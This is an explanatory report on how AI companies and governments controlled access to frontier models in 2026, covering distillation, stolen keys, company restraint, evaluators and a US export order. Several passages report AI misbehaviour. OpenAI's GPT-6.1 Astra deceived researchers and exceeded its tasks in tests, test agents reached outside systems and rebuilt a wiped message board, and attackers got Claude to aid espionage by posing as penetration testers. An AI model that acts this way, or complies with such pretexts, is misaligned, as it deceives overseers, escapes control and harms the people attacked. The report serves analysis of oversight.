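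Some people used Claude without knowing it. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as those of its own model. Anthropic thinks one of these customers probably had links to the Chinese military and was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. An identity check could not have caught this customer, because they never applied to Anthropic for access.

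These numbers come from a company that supports export controls and competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check the records behind them. The three companies named in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

Stricter controls seem to have worked better. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. Zhipu did try to collect Fable's answers on computer security, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which its staff thought had weaker safeguards. At the time, Zhipu was preparing GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that trails the frontier by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Despite Fable's safeguards, Zhipu could still learn from any good model with weaker ones.

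Anthropic can now make the users of suspicious accounts verify their identity and ban those who fail. But in June it could not sort its users by nationality when the US government told it to exclude foreigners.

### Access through someone else

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced that about fifty organisations would get the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks later that they had been using it regularly. According to Fortune (2026), one of them had links to a company that supplied services to Anthropic. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the group had the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

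Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model through a supplier's systems, and that it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a California Cybersecurity Integration Center bulletin for public agencies, reported that three outsiders had gained access and that Anthropic had revoked it by 28 April. The outsiders had not used the model for cybersecurity, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users* (2026). The leak therefore seems to have done little harm, but people with worse intentions could have got in the same way.

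The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that have access. Suppose each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak would be:

with 50 organisations: 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

with 200 organisations: 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

The 2% is invented, but Anthropic did expand access from about 50 organisations to about 200 between April and June. Suppliers add to that number. A provider that wants to help more defenders should therefore expect leaks, and must be able to detect them and cut off access quickly.

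Thieves can also steal a customer's access. Anthropic's September report describes criminals, probably affiliated with a group called ShinyHunters, who stole AI access keys during break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Vetting the key's owner more thoroughly would have made no difference, because the owner was honest. Better security at the customer might have prevented the theft, and faster detection would have ended the misuse sooner.

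### Customers who lie about their purpose

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state. In September 2025, Anthropic found the group using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the detailed work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

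The group had got Claude to help by claiming to work for security companies testing their clients' defences. Anthropic's systems eventually detected the sustained activity, and its staff spent ten days tracing the operation and closing accounts. Anthropic now asks penetration testers for business records, staff certificates and a client reference, which would catch anyone with only a cover story.

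A state can set up a more convincing front. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a case from OpenAI's October 2026 report, in which Russian operatives ran a research centre in Latin America under an invented identity. They hired local researchers, who apparently did honest work without knowing who employed them. A front company with real staff and clients might pass most checks on its documents.

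OpenAI closed the accounts, but the operation had not depended much on ChatGPT. The centre's employees had themselves written much of what it published. The operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also used it to forge leaked documents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that nearly 100 articles appeared under the names of seven journalists invented by an Iranian network. OpenAI found that campaigns reached more people by getting stories into established news outlets than by using fake social media accounts. The operatives could have used many other models to write the same text, so losing their accounts probably did little to hinder them.

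Even a provider that reads every message may not recognise their purpose. In one of Anthropic's September cases, a network of fake dating apps used Claude to write about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, but the apps were defrauding their users, who thought they were talking to real people and paid to continue.

Ansari finds that providers' tools work against users with low or medium skills if the organisation running the model cooperates, but that none is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. These cases fit that finding fairly well, although some of the state-backed groups were caught.

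### Cases that nobody caught

All these examples come from operations that companies discovered, so they cannot show how many the companies missed. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. If it caught nine in ten of the accounts that broke these rules, it missed about 90, but if it caught one in ten, it missed about 7,500.

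The published cases are also unusual. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It sees only how people use Claude, so it cannot tell whether someone it bans continues with another company's model.

Providers could estimate how much misuse they miss by letting outside testers open accounts and harmlessly imitate it. If monitors flagged 60 of 100 such accounts, the provider could estimate that it detects roughly 60% of that kind of misuse. The rate would probably be lower for skilled attackers, who work harder than testers to stay hidden.

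### Screening 100,000 applicants

Providers also make mistakes in the other direction, by refusing honest people. Because malicious applicants are rare, even an accurate check refuses many more honest people than malicious ones. Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 10 of them are malicious. The check catches 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the others:

malicious applicants admitted: 10 × 0.05 = 0.5

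legitimate applicants refused: 99,990 × 0.02 ≈ 2,000

In each round, the provider turns away about 2,000 legitimate users, and it still admits one malicious applicant every two rounds on average. Fewer than one in 200 of the people it refuses are malicious.

A second review can reduce the damage. At half an hour per refusal, reviewing them all would take about 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of one person's work. A large AI company could afford that, but the review helps only if the reviewer can get evidence that the first check did not have, for example by calling an applicant's client.

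Checking fewer people does more to avoid refusing legitimate users. Suppose the provider lets everyone use the ordinary model and screens only the 2,000 people who ask for its most dangerous capabilities. If all 10 malicious applicants are among them, the same check catches as many of them as before but refuses about 40 legitimate users instead of 2,000. This is a good argument for tiered access, as long as the ordinary model is safe enough for everyone.

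The calculation assumes that each person applies once. A malicious applicant with a 5% chance of getting through under each new identity would have a better than even chance after 14 attempts:

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

At the same rate, a reseller that made 20,000 applications would get about 1,000 accounts. A check therefore has to ask for evidence that is expensive to fake, as well as detect false identities. An email address costs almost nothing, but a year-old business with two certified testers and a client reference takes time and money to fake, so few people could present 14 of them.

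### What exclusion prevents

Excluding someone from a model removes only the marginal risk, which is the harm they could not do with other tools. For biological weapons, the best evidence on beginners is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory near Boston. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

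The participants worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to find their own methods and choose their own materials. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety filters that usually screen requests. The researchers who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

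The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements involved.

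Other results suggest that AI gave some help. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and did so about six days sooner. The share of people reaching an intermediate step was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

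For the three core tasks together, beginners with AI were an estimated 1.32 times as likely to succeed as those without it, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 20 of 1,000 beginners could complete such a sequence without AI, about 26 would complete it with AI, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 47. On these figures, denying AI access to all 1,000 would prevent about six successes, but it might prevent several times as many, or none.

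So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial was too small to settle whether AI makes a difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete them. At the success rates they found, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that AI makes no difference.

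The age of the models matters even more. The trial ended in August 2025, and participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4. These often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which held people back in the assembly task. A model that avoided these mistakes might help beginners much more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and mention newer biology tools that make fewer such errors.

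The trial also did not test everything a real attacker would have to do. Participants already had a laboratory and materials and could work on the tasks separately, so their work was easier than it would be for an attacker starting from nothing. But a trained biologist might get much more from the same model than a beginner who cannot tell when it is wrong.

The trial therefore gives little support for keeping beginners away from the models of mid-2025, and it cannot show whether the models of late 2026 need stricter controls. Answering that would require another trial with current models and more participants, including some with laboratory training.

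The evidence that models help is better for hacking. The espionage group handed most of the work in its 2025 campaign to Claude, although Claude invented some of its findings, so the attackers had to check them. Anthropic's September report describes individuals running campaigns that a year earlier would have required many skilled people. A banned hacker can switch to an open-weight model, so a ban mainly delays them by the months that such models lag behind the most advanced ones.

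### Whether early access helps defenders

Defenders can use the delay to find and repair flaws, but in 2026 they found flaws much faster than they repaired them. Reporting a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the update. A list of thousands of unrepaired flaws would also be very useful to anyone who stole it.

The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of success, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose defenders find 5,000 flaws but have time to repair only 200, and attackers would eventually use 50 of the 5,000. If the defenders repair flaws in no particular order, they can expect to fix two of those 50:

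50 × 200 ÷ 5,000 = 2

If they guess well enough that the 200 flaws they repair include half of the 50, they fix 25. Better choices about which flaws to repair would then do far more good than finding another 5,000, although it is hard to predict which ones attackers will use.

Early access has also uncovered flaws in classified US government systems, where outsiders could not have looked. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* (2026) reported in June that it was unclear whether attackers could have exploited those flaws immediately. No one has yet published an estimate of how many attacks early access has prevented, which would be the best test of whether favouring defenders works.

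Many defenders struggle mainly with installing fixes, and a stronger model does not remove that obstacle. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center says public agencies are slow to patch because taking systems offline can disrupt services people depend on. It advised agencies to take steps within 30 to 90 days to patch critical flaws faster. An agency that can't spare the staff or take its systems offline gains little from learning about a flaw two months before an attacker does.

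## Do AI companies hold back when it costs them?

Customer checks restrain the people who use a model, but usually only a company's own managers can restrain the company. They decide when a model is ready, whether a test is safe to run and when to start the next training run, mostly under rules the company wrote itself. These rules protect the public only if managers follow them even when breaking them would be more profitable. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic chose to hold back even though it delayed their work. AI companies also had several accidents in 2025 and 2026 that someone could have prevented with little effort.

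### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. But in internal tests it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

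The company appears to have made the decision itself, by its own standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, notes that its main safety rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, sometimes goes beyond the law. OpenAI can also rewrite that rulebook, and began to do so in August.

Outsiders could hardly have forced the same decision in time. California's SB 53 lets the state fine companies but not block a release. The US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw models in June, and since August the European Commission has been able to order a model off the EU market, but officials would first have had to learn the results of OpenAI's tests.

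The cancellation probably cost OpenAI less than it seems, because customers always had a recent model to pay for. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the cancelled model back, since a model that deceives its users is a bad product. A harder test of restraint would be a model that customers like and that endangers only other people.

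eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. An unreleased model had reached outside systems during a security test, and OpenAI wanted stronger safeguards before continuing. This is better evidence of restraint than the cancelled release, because no customer was waiting to judge the result, though OpenAI acted only after the incident.

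### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic says that no accident prompted the delay. It had decided that its next generation of models needed better protection against theft and better alignment, which is how reliably a model does what its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would wait longer if necessary.

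Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and will decide for itself which models advance the frontier. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long.

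Nobody outside Anthropic compelled either step, and the company could lawfully abandon both. Outsiders also cannot easily confirm them. One reader of StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved its computing power to later stages of training anyway. Another thought a whistleblower would expose such a public deception. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, so shareholders could sue over a false statement about its plans. The risk of lawsuits gives the company a reason to be truthful about the delay, but not a reason to keep to it.

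Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival were 13 weeks, the delay would use up almost half of it.

### How much time the delays buy

The benefit to everyone else looks much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the delay. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei could still be right about the commercial cost, because a company can lose six weeks of sales while its research hardly slows. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, and by January they may have better training methods than they had in November.

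The waiting period would do more because it would apply to every new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later, once | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
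| 14-day wait for every model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, and 4 weeks to automating nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | About 2 months to fully automated AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automating nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |

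Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose each new model would let them work 20% faster than the last. In 14 days with the old model, they would do work that takes 14 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 11.7 days with the new one, so each 14-day wait would delay them by about 2.3 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six such waits would add about 14 days in total, compared with 84 if research stopped during each one. The forecasting model gives larger figures than this simple sum, partly because delaying one AI model also delays its successors.

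Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly short. Lifland is less critical and values the practice companies would get in waiting at all, but would prefer a pause in AI research while governments negotiate an international slowdown. These estimates all describe events nobody has observed, and Lifland stresses their uncertainty, but they suggest that a delay can significantly disadvantage a company without giving anyone much more time to prepare.

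### Accidents that were cheap to prevent

Companies could have prevented some of the worst failures without such a sacrifice. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A senior engineer said that an employee had added them without asking anyone. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. According to xAI, someone had again changed its instructions without authorisation, this time by bypassing the company's review process.

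xAI therefore had a rule, but one person could break it. After the second incident, the company promised to publish Grok's instructions, monitor its answers around the clock and add checks so that no employee could change the instructions without review. A second person's approval takes a few minutes, and xAI had had three months since February to require one. No outsider had to approve changes to Grok's instructions, and outsiders learned of both changes only from the chatbot's behaviour.

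Anthropic's four accidental break-ins of 2026 began when a misconfiguration left a security test environment, run by an outside supplier, connected to the internet. The models' instructions described a simulation. Anthropic or the supplier could have cut the connection, but neither knew it existed. The evidence was in Anthropic's records, but staff searched for it only after OpenAI had disclosed its break-ins. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the staff at first found only three of the four incidents. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

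OpenAI's engineers had a warning in May 2026, when they noticed unauthorised traffic that they did not understand until July. At one point, OpenAI rebuilt a service that the agents in its tests were using and wiped the message board they had set up on it. When the tests restarted, the agents built another within days. Stopping the tests in May to investigate the traffic would have taken OpenAI some time, but by August it was pausing its largest training run.

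Rosenbacke and colleagues think laboratories should record how long they take to assess a problem adequately after its first sign. At OpenAI this took about two months, although its staff had full access to the systems. An outside regulator would have started with less information and probably taken longer.

In all these accidents, the people with the authority to stop the work did not have the facts, so they never had to choose between safety and profit. Senior managers did face a clear decision over the cancelled model and the delayed training run. Companies seem better at refusing to release something they know is faulty than at noticing that routine work has become dangerous. A new board or committee will help them notice such dangers only if warnings reach it.

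### Boards and trusts

The best-known attempt by an AI company's board to overrule its management came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The dismissal had little to do with a particular model. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled OpenAI, and investors had no vote on who ran the company. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within a week (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*), and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

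A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it. The dismissal is therefore a poor test of whether a board would stop a dangerous model, but it showed that a board with full legal authority can lose to employees and investors able to take the company's value elsewhere.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new for-profit company and the power to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained these commitments before they let the restructuring go ahead, so officials outside OpenAI could hold it to them. However, the two boards initially had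 the same members, except for the committee's chair, who sat only on the Foundation's board.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of the directors. Its appointees include Jay Kreps, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, in 2025. But the trust can influence a particular release only through the directors it chooses. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

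There is no public record of OpenAI's committee halting a release against management's wishes, or of Anthropic's trust removing a director over safety. OpenAI announced the end of GPT-6.1 Astra as a company decision, and Amodei wrote that "we" had decided to delay pretraining. The threat of a veto may have influenced these choices, since managers often give way when they expect to lose an argument. But outsiders cannot tell whether it did, and the only dismissal on record failed.

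### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators can at least find out what managers know. In September 2026, Altman promised, as Anthropic had, to give them employee-level access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the evaluation group METR had started work.

The team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

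A separate METR report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows how much redactions can matter. Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR was free to state its main conclusions, including that AI was probably responsible for much of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. This may well be true, and publishing such evidence could make the race worse. Still, readers have to trust METR's judgement, even though METR acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

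On the same day, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for such acceleration. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen from current models. METR had no authority over Anthropic. The timing suggests that its review may have had some influence, although Anthropic gave a different reason.

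METR also reported in October that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents had serious gaps. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors every run of its most capable models. This is a fairly clear case of a company fixing a weakness that outsiders found, though the fix probably cost much less than delaying a model would have.

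Accenture, a consulting company, will place evaluators inside Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic is paying Accenture and admits that pooled or government money would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic itself lists as a requirement that such evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, which is hard to reconcile with a contract of this size. No standards yet exist for what these evaluators may see or how they should report it.

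### Rivals and shareholders

Evaluators can tell the public that a company is moving too fast, but the company may already know. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately.

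Investors add to the pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments like these needs its revenue to grow quickly. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay, after falling below their initial price the week before, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought that six weeks would hardly affect the business. They might react differently to a delay of six months.

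Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then usually take more interest in those practices. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, which followed Anthropic's, fits this account. But admitting evaluators is a small burden compared with losing a lead, and there is much less evidence that companies copy one another's delays.

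*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower progress, and within a day the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had expressed support. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

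AI companies could lose much less by holding back if they agreed on actual limits. Suppose two companies each have half the market, and either would lose a tenth of its customers to the other if it alone delayed a product by six weeks. Neither wants to go first. If both delay, neither loses customers to the other, and the public still gets the six-week delay. But the companies would need to trust each other, and competitors who agree to delay their products may break antitrust law unless the government approves.

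OpenAI says it will develop standards with other frontier laboratories, with or without government support, and wants international agreement on when development should slow or stop. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the companies would revise the limits over time.

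OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Calculating perplexity takes little computing power and gives one number for every model. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan still published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on a measure. Neither company has yet agreed to a limit that the other could enforce.

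## Can a government decide fairly who gets access?

A government can enforce a limit on both OpenAI and Anthropic, which have not agreed on one that either could enforce against the other. The US government began doing this in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back a third. It acted very quickly, and in November it was still refusing to publish its rules.

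Five tests from other kinds of regulation help to judge whether a government's decisions about access are fair: a published standard, stated reasons, equal treatment, a time limit, and review by a court.

### What the President ordered

In the spring, the White House was already opposing Anthropic's plan to give Claude Mythos Preview to 70 more organisations, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. It cited national security, but it also objected as a customer would rather than a regulator, doubting that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

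On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking and related skills, and to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the benchmark to decide which models fell into that category. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, and then give early access to "trusted partners" that the developer had selected with officials.

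The order sets no limit on how long the partners' early access may last. Selected partners had early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for 12 days that summer. If the government had a model for the full 30 days and partners then had it for another 12, the public would get it six weeks after officials first received it.

The order says its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance". It also says it gives nobody a right they could enforce against the government in court, which is standard wording in executive orders.

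The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, or if the review is too short to find the dangers. It also warned that attackers might target the sensitive model details the government would collect. Another gap is that the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at finding software flaws might never count as a covered model.

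### Ninety minutes to comply

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for the government's records, alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The government did not publish the letter, but an official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent it (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

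Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time (The Next Web, 2026). Guessing from location and payment details would not have worked, since a French engineer living in Boston, for example, would have looked American. If Anthropic had 100 million foreign users, identifying 99% of them correctly would still have let a million through.

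The reason for the letter is disputed. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* says that officials acted after they were alarmed by another company's report of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence, but that it had seen a report it believed was behind the order. It said the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration found a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

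Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and officials may have known things they did not tell the company. But outsiders could test the claim about GPT-5.5. If it is right, the order removed an ability that an attacker could have got from another company the same evening.

American and British testers examined Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. CEPA, a think tank, objects that the government cleared the model and then had it disabled within 24 hours of a company's complaint. A developer gains little from passing a review if officials can reverse the result in a day without explaining why.

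The government then restored access in stages, starting with Mythos 5 for a limited group that agencies had designated as trusted partners. On 30 June the department lifted all the controls, and the public got Fable 5 back after 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 and showed officials the models in advance. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released them only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a wide launch on 8 July, according to Axios reporting cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has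 Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### When is using a model an export?

Export law deals mainly with things that leave the country or that a foreigner receives. When someone abroad uses a hosted model, the weights can stay on an American server while the customer sends questions and gets answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security had long held that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, so by analogy, providing access to a model might not be one either.

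The government can point out that American law already treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is probably why the letter mentioned Anthropic's staff. That argument is much stronger for an engineer who can open the files containing the model's weights than for a customer who sees only its answers.

Commerce can also require a licence because of what a product might be used for. According to an analysis in Just Security, the department can privately "inform" a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. It has regularly sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters name specific buyers, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world.

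An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog examines the provisions that the letter cited. One covers military-intelligence use by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It would not obviously cover a dentist in Canada, whom the order also cut off, and the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The other provision lets an agency set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It seems a better fit because it doesn't depend on finding a hostile user.

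The essay also identifies a plausible defence for Anthropic over Fable 5, because the export rules exempt software that is already widely available. If using a hosted model transfers no software to the user, it is hard to say what Anthropic exported. If it does transfer software, Anthropic had already transferred Fable 5 to an enormous number of people, so it starts to look widely available. The government could answer that people who can use a model still cannot copy it, so nobody has published it in the ordinary sense. The defence would not help with Mythos 5, which the general public could never use.

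Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order. It argued that the order exceeded what the export control statute allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a judge to decide whether access is an export.

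### Seven unpublished pages

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not say what was in it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day it showed the framework to staff from selected technology companies. People briefed on those meetings described the framework to reporters.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities that poses a national security risk, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, fewer employees may use it, and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for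 release. This makes the tests more realistic, but by then a company's staff may have been using the model for months.

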